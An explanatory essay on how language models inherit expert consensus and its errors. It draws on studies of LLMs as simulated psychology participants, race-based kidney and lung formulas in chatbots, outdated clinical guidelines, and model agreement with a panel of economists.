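Most of these myths are common among teachers, while researchers have spent years writing against them. A model can avoid them by following the specialists, as in the experiments of Abreu and colleagues, where models did well because people wrote mostly about what they knew. Ego depletion is harder because psychologists themselves published and taught it. They did the same with power posing (the claim that an expansive posture makes people bolder) and much of social priming, such as the claim that reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly. To get these subjects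 right, a model has to follow the later specialists, who have had less time to write.

### Playing the participant

Some researchers hope to save time and money by using language models instead of human participants. They give a model the text of an experiment, collect perhaps a thousand answers, and analyze them the same way the original study did.

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated 28 psychology experiments with human participants. They could analyse only eight, because in the other six the model gave almost the same answer on every run. GPT-3.5 reproduced the original finding in three of the eight, while the human replications had reproduced four. It described itself as politically conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as liberal in 99.3% when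 the researchers reversed the order of the options.

One of the three findings that GPT-3.5 reproduced had failed to replicate in humans. In a 1993 study, people read about a custody dispute between an average parent and a parent with striking good and bad points. They were more likely to pick the striking parent whether they were asked who should get custody or who should be denied it. Many Labs 2 found the opposite pattern, but GPT-3.5 reproduced the original one, with an effect six times as large. In this case the model matched the published literature better than it matched people. The result may be specific to one model, because none of the four models tested in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) showed the original effect.

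Cui and colleagues ran dozens of psychology experiments on GPT-4. According to the summary in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026), GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of the published main effects and 46–63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. It often produced larger effects than people did, and it produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

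The rate of 73–81% measures agreement with the original papers, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean success. When Tyner and colleagues repeated psychology studies, only about half of the papers held up. The comparison is loose because Cui's experiments were different and may have been more robust. Still, a model that reproduces published findings more often than human participants do is a poor guide to how people behave.

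Part of the excess probably comes from how little a model's answers vary. Psychologists often measure the size of an effect as

d = (difference between the groups' average answers) ÷ (standard deviation of the answers)

Suppose two groups give average ratings of 5.0 and 5.2. If the standard deviation is 2, as it might be among people, d is 0.1, a tiny effect. If a model gives nearly the same rating every time and the standard deviation is 0.05, the same difference gives a d of 4. Saynova and colleagues found 12 effects above 4 when they ran their models at low temperatures. The largest was 21.6, while none in the human replications exceeded 2. When responses vary this little, almost any change of wording can appear to have a large effect.

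A model may also respond to familiar wording and miss the meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) altered a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. People gave an average rating of −2.94, meaning quite immoral, to someone who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him". When the last words became "to shave him", the average rose to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's rating went only from −3.90 to −3.82.

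GPT-4o-mini was a small model, and stronger models do better on at least some tasks. Hoq and Weninger had three models rate the accuracy of political headlines while playing real participants from an earlier experiment. People rated headlines that suited their own side as more accurate than those that suited the other side. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of that gap, Gemma 2 9B reproduced 36%, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed no gap.

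### Predicting which findings hold up

Saynova and colleagues used simulated participants to predict which studies would replicate. They had four models answer the questions from the same 14 Many Labs 2 studies that Park and colleagues used. Nine of these had replicated in humans and five hadn't. If the original effect appeared in a model's answers, they counted the study as predicted to replicate.

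They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted successes that did replicate) with recall (the share of real successes that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best highlighted result is an F1 score of 0.77, from Mistral 7B, a small open model that gave usable answers for 11 of the studies. Seven of those 11 had replicated. Mistral predicted that six would replicate and was right about five of them. Predicting that all 11 would replicate, without reading any of them, would score 0.78. Mistral does slightly better on accuracy, with 8 of 11 predictions correct compared with 7 for the blanket guess, but a difference of one study is far too small to show that the method works.

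Other tests reward a model for predicting what a paper reported, whether or not it was true. Richter and colleagues describe an experiment in which models and neuroscientists saw two versions of a journal abstract, one genuine and one with the result changed, for example from an increase to a decrease. The models picked the genuine version 81.4% of the time and the neuroscientists 63.4%. The published result always counted as the right answer, so a model that had absorbed a field's shared mistakes would have gained points on the papers that contained them.

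The best evidence that models can go beyond the literature comes from experiments they couldn't have read about. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and nearly 120,000 American participants. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to change a hypothesis to fit the data. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers, and its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, so the model wasn't simply recalling the results.

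GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. This fits the voting effect in the chess models and gives no sign that GPT-4 had information the forecasters collectively lacked. GPT-4 also consistently overestimated the size of the effects. Published psychology studies overestimate them too, judging by how much effects shrink in replications, so GPT-4 may have learned to overestimate from inflated results. It could equally have done so because the participants it simulated reacted too strongly.

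Imitating experts' judgments directly has worked less well. Tyner's replications were part of SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded in the hope of giving each scientific claim a kind of credit score. *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that SCORE researchers designed to predict how experts would rate a claim's chances of replicating. The systems matched the spread of the experts' ratings modestly well but couldn't tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications, according to The New York Times. The systems seem to have copied the experts' general level of confidence but not their ability to predict which claims would replicate.

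Programs did better once they had more results to learn from. In 2025 the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* invited teams to predict replication outcomes using language models or any other automated method. The teams saw each claim with details of its paper and, where available, its effect size and p-value (a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect). One claim was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. The replication results for the first round were unpublished, so no program could have had access to them.

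The table uses figures from the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. A team beat the baseline if its Brier score was below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The last column compares the 20% of claims that the teams' programs rated most likely to replicate with the 20% they rated least likely.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat the baseline | Difference in replication rate, top fifth minus bottom fifth |
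|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 percentage points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | about 45 percentage points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 percentage points |

The organisers gave the teams the first round's results before the second round, which may explain much of the improvement. New teams and better methods probably also helped. The third round used claims about health behaviour from a different project, and the programs were too confident about the claims they rated highest.

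Research on simulated participants provides similar evidence. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 2.9 million answers from real participants in 210 experiments. Their strongest model's predictions for completely new studies became 36% better aligned with people's answers. Participants' answers are a better source than journal articles for this purpose because they include experiments that found no effect.

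The credit a model deserves for a correct prediction depends on what was in its training data. Many Labs 2 published its results in 2018, so a current model that doubts one of the failed studies may only be repeating the replication report. A model can't repeat unpublished results, but it could have learned from methodologists' long-standing warnings about small samples and results that barely reach statistical significance. A model that applies those warnings to a new claim goes beyond anything written about that claim, much like the models that linked facts from two different experts in the experiments of Abreu and colleagues. But it still depends on critics within the field having worked out what to distrust.

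A high correlation across hundreds of effects can't show that a model avoids the errors in a consensus, because a model could achieve it while making the same mistakes as the forecasters. Researchers would need to look separately at claims that nearly all forecasters expected to replicate but that failed, and check whether the model gave those claims low odds without also giving low odds to the ones that replicated.

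## Race-based medicine and revised clinical guidelines

When a medical society changes its advice, it usually publishes a new guideline to replace the old one. This makes changes easier to track than in psychology, where someone who wants to know whether a finding still stands has to search for replications. A change doesn't always mean the old advice was wrong. A committee may revise a guideline because a new drug has come out or because its members now weigh a harm differently. Still, guidelines give researchers many dated pairs of old and new recommendations, which they can use to check which version a model repeats.

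### Race in kidney and lung formulas

Laboratories can't easily measure how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood. They estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, give the structure of the standard formula of 2009:

eGFR = μ × min(Scr/κ, 1)^β₁ × max(Scr/κ, 1)^β₂ × γ^age × δ [if female] × ε [if Black]

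Here eGFR is the estimated filtration rate, Scr is the creatinine level, and κ is a reference level that differs between men and women. Researchers fitted the remaining constants to patient data. The last, ε, was 1.159, so a Black patient got an estimate almost 16% higher than a white patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level.

The multiplier came from studies in which Black participants had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than white participants whose kidneys filtered equally well. Researchers often attributed this to greater muscle mass, on weak evidence. An earlier formula, from 1999, used a multiplier of about 1.21.

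For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 formula gives an eGFR of 17.9 if he is white and 20.8 if he is Black. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to 20, so only the white man qualifies. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula without race, which gives both men about 19.

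The old multiplier is an imperfect example of a consensus error, because the new formula wasn't more accurate for every group. In validation data, the new formula slightly underestimated kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimated it in everyone else. The task force was also judging which mistakes do more harm and whether a social category belongs in a formula for kidney function. The claim about muscle mass is a better candidate for a plain error.

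Race adjustment has a longer history in lung testing. In the 1850s Samuel Cartwright, a Southern doctor who defended slavery, claimed that Black people's lungs held about 20% less air than white people's. Modern laboratories commonly set the expected capacity for Black patients 10–15% lower. Suppose the expected volume for a white man of a certain age and height is 4.0 litres, and a Black man of the same age and height breathes out 3.0. His result is 75% of the white standard, below the traditional cut-off of 80%. Against a standard set 10% lower, it is 83%, which counts as normal. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended that laboratories stop using separate standards for each race.

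### Nine questions for four chatbots

Han and colleagues describe an earlier study by Omiye and colleagues, which found that chatbots still recommended both adjustments. Between May and August 2023, Omiye's team asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two physicians checked every answer for discredited claims about race.

| Subject | What the chatbots answered | Standing of the race-based answer |
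|---|---|---|
| Kidney function (two questions) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used race in some runs, even when the question didn't mention it | Official guidance until 2021 |
| Lung capacity (three questions) | Race-based answers appeared when the question mentioned a Black patient, and never otherwise | Official guidance until 2023 |
| Skin thickness | All four described a racial difference that doesn't exist | Never sound |
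| Pain threshold | GPT-4 was right every time, while Claude sometimes claimed a biological difference | Never sound |
| Brain size | All four rejected the supposed difference | Never sound |
| Genetic basis of race | Almost all answers were right | Never sound |

The first two rows describe a different failure from the rest. GPT-4's training text mostly ended in September 2021, the month the kidney task force reported, and the Thoracic Society published its recommendation only months before the test. On lung capacity, GPT-4 was repeating what was in any good medical textbook of the time. The model still inherited a consensus, but with that cutoff it could hardly have repeated the correction.

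There is no such excuse for the myth about race and skin thickness, which some doctors also believed. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* describes a 2016 experiment in which 222 medical students and residents rated the pain of one Black and one white patient and judged a list of claims about race and biology. Some accepted false claims about skin or pain, and those beliefs affected how they said they would treat patients.

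The chatbots did best on brain size and genetics, where the racist claims are notorious and many people have written against them. Human raters would also have noticed a bad answer on those subjects during preference fine-tuning. Hardly anyone writes about skin thickness, just as hardly anyone wrote about the retracted claim about the fossil cheetah.

### Later tests

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* reports how two Google medical models, Med-PaLM and its successor Med-PaLM 2, answered the same nine questions. These models are now old too. Med-PaLM 2's answers on lung capacity, brain size and the genetics of race rejected the false premises, but its other answers repeated some of the earlier faults.

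Han and colleagues tried to measure directly the race adjustment in language models' estimates of kidney function. They invented 20,000 patients with random ages, creatinine levels, sexes and races (Black or white), and asked three models to estimate each patient's filtration rate. They then took logarithms of the formula, which turns the multiplication into addition, and used ordinary regression to find the multiplier for Black patients that best fitted each model's answers. A multiplier of 1 would mean that race did not affect the model's estimates.

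GPT-4's multiplier was 1.153, almost the same as the 2009 formula's. Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 1.008, which is almost no adjustment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 1.227, larger than the official adjustment had been. That version was dated October 2024, three years after the task force dropped the adjustment, so a late cutoff did not prevent the large multiplier. The figure is close to the 1.21 of the 1999 formula, which had been in print longest, though that could be a coincidence.

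The models don't seem to have used any formula. GPT-4's estimates averaged about 112 and Claude's 109, while the 2009 formula gives 97 for the same patients and the 2021 formula gives 93. The racial gap appeared even though the estimates were rough guesses. A user who saw only one answer couldn't notice the gap, because race can change the number even when the model's explanation doesn't mention it.

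All three models date from 2023 and 2024. Another test measured a related bias in newer reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. According to HospiMedica's *Study Reveals Persistent Race and Gender Bias in Medical AI Models*, researchers had two such models write 36,000 short descriptions of patients with common conditions, then compared the patients' race and gender with the actual demographics of each disease. OpenAI's o3-mini significantly misrepresented 78% of conditions, compared with 67% for GPT-4 in an earlier analysis.

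Part of this distortion may come from the voting effect seen in the chess models. If most people with some disease are Black women, a model that always describes the most likely patient will describe only Black women. This can happen even if the literature contains no false beliefs, so better reasoning about medicine wouldn't necessarily fix it.

### What models remember of a revised guideline

The two race adjustments are famous cases, but *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary guideline revisions. The researchers collected old and current versions of guidelines from the same organisation and used language models to extract 721 differences between them. For example, the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity changed its treatment advice between 2018 and 2024 as new weight-loss drugs became available.

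Each difference became a closed-book multiple-choice question. The options were the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible answers that matched neither version, and "I don't know". The table shows some of the results. Its last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of wrong choices that were outdated advice, excluding refusals and unusable answers. A model that picked at random among the three wrong options would score 33%.

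| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Other wrong options | Outdated share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 55% |

The small models make more mistakes of every kind than the large ones. The large models almost never choose options that no guideline supported, and most of their remaining mistakes repeat official advice that has since been revised. This is roughly what we would expect if greater ability removes scattered errors faster than shared ones. The invented options may also have been easier to rule out.

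Even so, the models usually gave the current advice, doing better than a crude count of documents might have predicted. The questions named the guideline's year, which helped. Many of the revisions were also old, some from as far back as 2008, so there had been years for documents repeating the new advice to accumulate. Accuracy fell steadily for more recent guidelines, which Guan and colleagues suggest is because fewer documents repeat them.

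The decline didn't steepen at the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models answered some questions correctly about guidelines that probably weren't in their training data. Committees often revise a guideline years after the trials that justify the change, so a model might have learned the new view from the trials. Or the current option may just have looked more modern than the others.

When a question asked for an earlier guideline by its year, the models' accuracy fell to between a quarter and a little over half of their accuracy on current guidelines. In another test, Guan and colleagues paired old and new statements and asked whether each was in force in every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old statement to the new one at the right time in about 4% of cases. In 78%, its answers went back and forth with no clear pattern. It had learned both recommendations without firmly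 attaching dates to them, which matters for a doctor reading a patient's old records and for anyone who hopes a model will sort old advice from new by date.

Search didn't reliably fix this. One set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current advice by 5.6 percentage points, and another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure the researchers examined, the model found the right guideline along with documents that conflicted with it, then answered wrongly.

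In the Google study *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors, and wrote 630 open-ended patient cases in which the right answer depended on what had changed. Seven Gemini models followed the new advice in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search added 4.6 points, and putting the revised entry in the prompt added 15.0. With the superseded entry in the prompt, every model scored lower than it did unaided, so a hospital that forgets to update its document library could end up with a worse assistant than one with no library.

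The same study found a separate bias toward American guidance. Where American and international guidance differed, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the American version of a case. They sometimes used British terms, such as 999 for an ambulance, while still applying American thresholds. The consensus a model inherits depends partly on which country's doctors wrote more of its training text.

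### When the new advice is in the prompt

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested how well models update old advice when guidelines change. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 revisions of individual recommendations. Models are tested under three conditions: with the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, with only the old recommendation, or with neither. The main results come from the first condition, which should be the easiest because the model shouldn't need to remember the new guideline.

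GPT-5 graded each answer on whether it reflected the direction of the change, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the revision.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma 27B, a medical model | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
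| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an answer can be half updated. The example concerns thyroid cancer that has grown into nearby tissue and that surgeons can't remove. Doctors used to routinely give these patients a whole-body scan with radioactive iodine. The latest American cancer guidelines put immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment first, which makes the routine scan obsolete.

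Suppose a model is given both versions and answers, "Offer radiotherapy or drug treatment promptly." This reflects the change but omits the condition that surgeons can't remove the tumour, so a doctor who followed it literally might send someone with an operable cancer for radiotherapy. If the model instead recommends radiotherapy "after a whole-body iodine scan", it has mixed the two versions, and the patient waits for a test that the new guideline no longer recommends. Both answers would fail the third point, but only the second would fail because it keeps old advice.

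In ChronoEvo, the first kind of failure is much more common. Qwen3-4B failed to incorporate the change fully in 41.5% of its answers. It wrongly kept outdated advice in 5.9% and combined incompatible old and new advice in 4.5%. Together, these account for at most about a quarter of the incomplete answers. The rest often left out details or conditions, or gave advice of the wrong strength or for the wrong group of patients.

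Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence ahead of the old recommendation. Outdated advice fell to 4.3% of answers and mixtures of old and new advice to 2.7%, while clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of answers that fully incorporated the new evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance. An instruction to prefer new evidence can't help much when the model's answers already follow that evidence but omit details such as the dose.

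Qwen3-4B kept outdated advice most often when a revision changed only part of a recommendation. It did so in 10.7% of cases where the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of its advice, for instance from "should" to "may", in 10.6% where the advice now covered more patients, and in 9.2% where it covered fewer. The rate was 3.0% for entirely new recommendations, though these usually had less old advice to keep. The gap between recognising a change and fully incorporating it was widest for outright replacements, of which the model recognised 94.5% and fully incorporated 41.1%.

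Some of the shortfall probably comes from the test. The prompt asked for a concise recommendation, and the researchers capped Qwen3-4B's answers at 256 tokens, which may have led models to omit details. Longer recommendations were also much harder to incorporate fully, as expected when one missing item counts as failure. GPT-5 helped both to build the benchmark and to grade the answers.

However, two surgeons who graded 300 of the answers found an even wider gap than GPT-5 did between recognising the change and fully incorporating it. They judged that 92.3% of the answers recognised the change and 52.0% fully incorporated it. An omission may be weak evidence of what a model believes, but it may still harm a patient. The surgeons considered 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically incorrect.

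### Training on the old answer and the new one

Developers could also retrain a model when guidelines change. Huang and colleagues took current recommendations from American cancer guidelines and asked Qwen3-4B whether each one was correct. Whenever the model rejected a recommendation, they asked what it would advise instead and had it explain how the two differed. The model's alternative might be old doctrine or just a mistake, not necessarily advice from an earlier guideline.

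Another model turned this material into training exercises in four formats. Three formats covered one patient per exercise and required the model being trained to write a short answer, fill in a blank or select the right options. The fourth required it to match several related patients to answers from a shared list, so the right answer for one patient could be a tempting wrong answer for another.

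The test used 1,992 cases from a cancer registry, and the model had to work out how far each cancer had spread. Qwen3-4B got 57.6% right before the extra training. The matching exercises raised this to 64.8%, and the other formats raised it to between 61.5% and 62.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 65.1% with no special training. Matching also slightly improved Qwen3-4B's score on a general test of conversations with clinicians, while two methods that edit individual facts inside the model sharply lowered it.

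This is decent evidence that the arrangement of the contrasts matters. It doesn't show that contrasts are necessary, because none of the four training formats used the new recommendations without the rival answers. Even after the seven-point gain, more than a third of the cases were still wrong.

An outdated answer key can lead developers to discard a better model. MedGUIDE, an older test, has a set of lung cancer questions whose answer key mostly follows superseded guidance. After the matching exercises, Qwen3-4B's score on that set fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, but its score on the liver cancer questions, where the guidance hadn't changed, rose from 63.1% to 82.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers matched 85.1% of the outdated lung cancer key, perhaps because it had learned the old guidelines very thoroughly or had seen the test in training.

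### Guidelines and what happens to patients

In all of these studies, an answer counts as right when it matches the current guideline. In *Position* (2026), Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI needs a different target. A doctor in training spends years watching what happens to patients after treatment. The general medical language models that Kaul and Khurshid surveyed learned from publications, guidelines, exam questions and sometimes patients' notes. Only some much smaller models, which process sequences of medical events rather than language, learned from records that pair treatments with their results.

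Tests of these models often lack outcome data too. Kaul and Khurshid reviewed 4,609 published evaluations of language models in medicine and found only 16 that were reusable, dealt with treatment and used real patients' outcomes as the standard. Most of the studies on treatment used a guideline or a clinician's opinion as the standard.

A reanalysis of HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which GPT-4.1 grades other models' answers, shows that a grader's agreement with doctors can establish little about its accuracy. On 5,105 judgments about whether an answer was factually accurate, GPT-4.1 agreed with both doctors who had checked the answer 66% of the time. In the other cases, it disagreed with at least one doctor, and nobody had established who was right. The data would therefore fit GPT-4.1 being right every time or only 66% of the time.

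Kaul and Khurshid's most vivid case is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure. She was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can make the legs swell, and furosemide, which removes fluid, for the swelling. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, where one drug treats another's side effect. Furosemide also removes potassium, and her potassium was low. Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors that bases its answers on guidelines and other medical literature. It recommended more furosemide and two other drugs. Her doctor had stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she got better.

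This is a single case that the critics chose. American heart failure guidelines also warn against diltiazem in patients whose hearts pump as weakly as hers did, so a chatbot that applied the guidelines more carefully might have caught part of the problem. The cascade itself is harder to catch, because a flowchart that starts from current symptoms has no step for identifying which prescription caused them.

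Bergamaschi and colleagues point out in favor of guidelines that committees review the evidence systematically and grade its quality, which gives doctors a shared baseline even though they sometimes have good reasons to depart from it. Doctors also depart from it for no good reason. In the Google study, nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 cases, many of them outside their usual work, and the plans followed the guidance 50.5% of the time. After the physicians saw an AI's recommendation, that rose to 70.0%, mostly because they added things they had left out.

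Patients' records can also teach the wrong lesson. Doctors give stronger treatments to sicker people, and sicker people die more often. In this invented example, a drug reduces deaths in both groups of patients:

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 6 of 200 (3%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Everyone | 246 of 1,000 (24.6%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

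A model that learned only from the bottom row would conclude that the drug doubles the risk of death. It could correct for how ill each patient was if the records included that information, but they often leave out whatever made the doctor worry. This is another example of Hogarth's wicked environment. Kaul and Khurshid accept that the data have problems, but they still want models to train mostly on patient records. They then want the models to be tested more strictly, on how well they predict the results of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment.

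Prostate cancer screening, one of their examples, shows what such trials can correct. Many American doctors adopted a blood test called PSA in the 1990s, before any large trial had reported. The early signs looked excellent because men whose cancers were found by the test lived much longer after diagnosis than men who had gone to a doctor with symptoms. But earlier diagnosis can lengthen that period without delaying death. Suppose a man will die of prostate cancer at 75. He survives three years after diagnosis if symptoms reveal the cancer at 72, and ten if a test reveals it at 65.

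A trial avoids this trap by comparing deaths among everyone offered the test with deaths among everyone who wasn't. In an American trial of about 77,000 men, published in 2009, screening had found 22% more cancers after seven years but had not reduced deaths from the disease, with 50 in the screened group and 44 in the other. Some of the extra cancers would never have caused trouble, but treating them could leave men incontinent or impotent. In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, recommended against the test.

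Many men in the trial's comparison group had taken the test anyway, which would hide a benefit, and a large European trial did find fewer deaths among screened men. In 2018 the task force changed its advice again, leaving the decision to men aged 55 to 69 and their doctors. A model trained on hospital records from the 1990s would probably have learned that screening worked very well, because those records showed many men surviving for years after diagnosis. Doctors could use patients' outcomes to correct their views only once researchers had chosen the right outcome to measure and a fair comparison.

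AI advice can be checked in the same way. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised trial of an AI assistant in primary care. Clinicians who used it wrote better treatment plans, but there was no statistically significant reduction in the number of patients whose treatment had failed two weeks later.

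## Economists' opinions and measured economic effects

Economists can rarely settle a dispute about a tax or a minimum wage with a randomised trial, as doctors sometimes can with a drug, because governments don't assign such policies by lottery. Some of these disputes have lasted for decades. Researchers who test language models on economics therefore use leading economists' poll answers or the findings of published studies as a substitute for the truth. A study of each kind appeared in spring 2026, and their results seem to conflict on which way the models lean politically.

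### Agreement with a panel of economists

A research centre at the University of Chicago regularly asks leading academic economists whether they agree with short statements about the economy. The economists answer on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, collected 45,983 answers that 179 economists gave to 885 of these statements between 2011 and 2026. They also put the statements to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, telling each model to answer as an expert academic economist.

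Gürdal and Torul called a model accurate when it chose the economists' most common answer, whether or not that answer was right. They acknowledge this limitation. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Respondent | Chose the most common answer | Came within one step of it | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% | 6.7 |
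| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% | 6.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56.8% | 88.9% | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% | 8.4 |
| The economists themselves | 52.4% | not reported | 5.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 models chose the most common answer more often than the economists did. This looks like the voting effect from the chess models. Gürdal and Torul ran the models at temperature zero, so a model trained on economists' writing will tend to give the profession's usual answer. Individual economists have their own opinions and depart from the panel more often, and some of those departures were presumably correct.

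The exact scores slightly understate the agreement because the models almost never answered "strongly agree", probably an effect of fine-tuning. They were nearly certain to miss whenever that was the most common vote.

Nobody yet knows whether many of the panel's propositions are true. In *AI and Productivity Growth*, a poll of economists, the Kent Clark Center asked whether using AI over the next ten years would substantially raise the growth of income per person in the two decades after that. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley took those two decades to be 2033 to 2053. Nineteen economists voted "uncertain", 18 "agree" and one "disagree". Under Gürdal and Torul's rule, "uncertain" would be the accurate answer and "agree" an error, but the reverse would be true if one economist switched from "uncertain" to "agree".

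### Divided economists and new questions

The models did worse on recent propositions, which might suggest that their knowledge was out of date. Gürdal and Torul checked this by measuring error as the average distance, in steps, between the models' answers and the economists' most common one. Each later year added about 0.007 steps. When they also took into account how divided the economists were, the estimate became

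error = constant + 0.002 × year + 0.431 × spread + 0.008 × uncertain

Here "spread" is the standard deviation of the economists' votes, and "uncertain" is the percentage who chose that answer. If a proposition is ten years newer, that adds only 0.02 steps to the error, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If 40% of economists were uncertain about it instead of 10%, that adds 0.24 steps. The later propositions were harder mostly because they divided the panel more. The time trend was tiny even before accounting for this, with the year alone explaining 0.4% of the variation in error.

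Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models depend on a clear consensus in their training text and do badly where there isn't one. That is plausible, but the definition of accuracy guarantees some of the pattern. If 90% of economists give the same answer, an economist picked at random has a 90% chance of matching it. If the votes split 40–35–25, the chance of matching the most common answer is only 40%. A model could therefore understand both sides of a dispute perfectly and still score low.

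On the third of propositions that divided economists most, two models gave the same answer 61.0% of the time, compared with 31.2% for two economists. Across all the propositions, models from different companies agreed almost as often (69.2%) as models from the same company (70.8%).

Running the models at temperature zero probably explains some of this uniformity, and most people use chatbots at higher temperatures. Even so, someone who asks five chatbots about a disputed policy may get the same opinion from all of them, while five economists would have given several different ones.

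The panel's results are public, so a model could also have memorised them. To test for this, Gürdal and Torul took two models old enough to have plenty of propositions after their knowledge cutoffs. For each model, they compared propositions from the 18 months before the cutoff with those from the 18 months after, looking for a jump in error at the cutoff. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.213 steps, as one would expect if it had relied partly on memory. Claude 3 Haiku's error fell by 0.053 steps, which could easily be chance.

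Haiku's result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the model worked out its answers. The test could have missed a small jump. Economists often argue about a policy in print for years before the panel votes on it, so a model's training data can include the profession's view of a question without including the vote. Results from two old models also provide little evidence about current ones.

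### Confidence and dissent

On average, the models rated their confidence at 7.47 out of 10, compared with 5.78 for the economists. Grok 4.1 averaged 8.41 despite having the lowest score, and it answered "uncertain" to fewer than 1% of the propositions. Claude 3 Haiku was almost equally confident whether or not it matched the most common answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, choosing "uncertain" about a third of the time and reporting lower confidence on propositions that divided the economists.

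However, 13 of the 15 models were better calibrated than the economists, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Answers given with 70% confidence, for example, should be right about 70% of the time.

This is again partly because of how accuracy is defined. Economists who reported the highest confidence tended to hold minority views, and Gürdal and Torul's measure counts all of them as overconfident. But an economist with a good reason to disagree with her colleagues ought to be confident. For each additional point of confidence an economist reported, the models were on average 1.85 percentage points less likely to agree with her, and the pattern held for all 15 models. This is sensible if the majority is right, but if the consensus is wrong, the models would side against the few people who had noticed the error and were sure of it.

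### Nobel laureates and schools of thought

Gürdal and Torul also compared how often the models agreed with different economists who had answered the same proposition. Most models matched Nobel laureates slightly more often than other panel members. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points and was statistically significant for 13 of the 15 models. Gürdal and Torul think famous economists' views carry extra weight in the training text. Laureates may also vote with the majority more often, so any model that follows the majority would match them more. All 15 models agreed more with the American panel than with the European one, much as the Gemini models scored better on American medical guidance.

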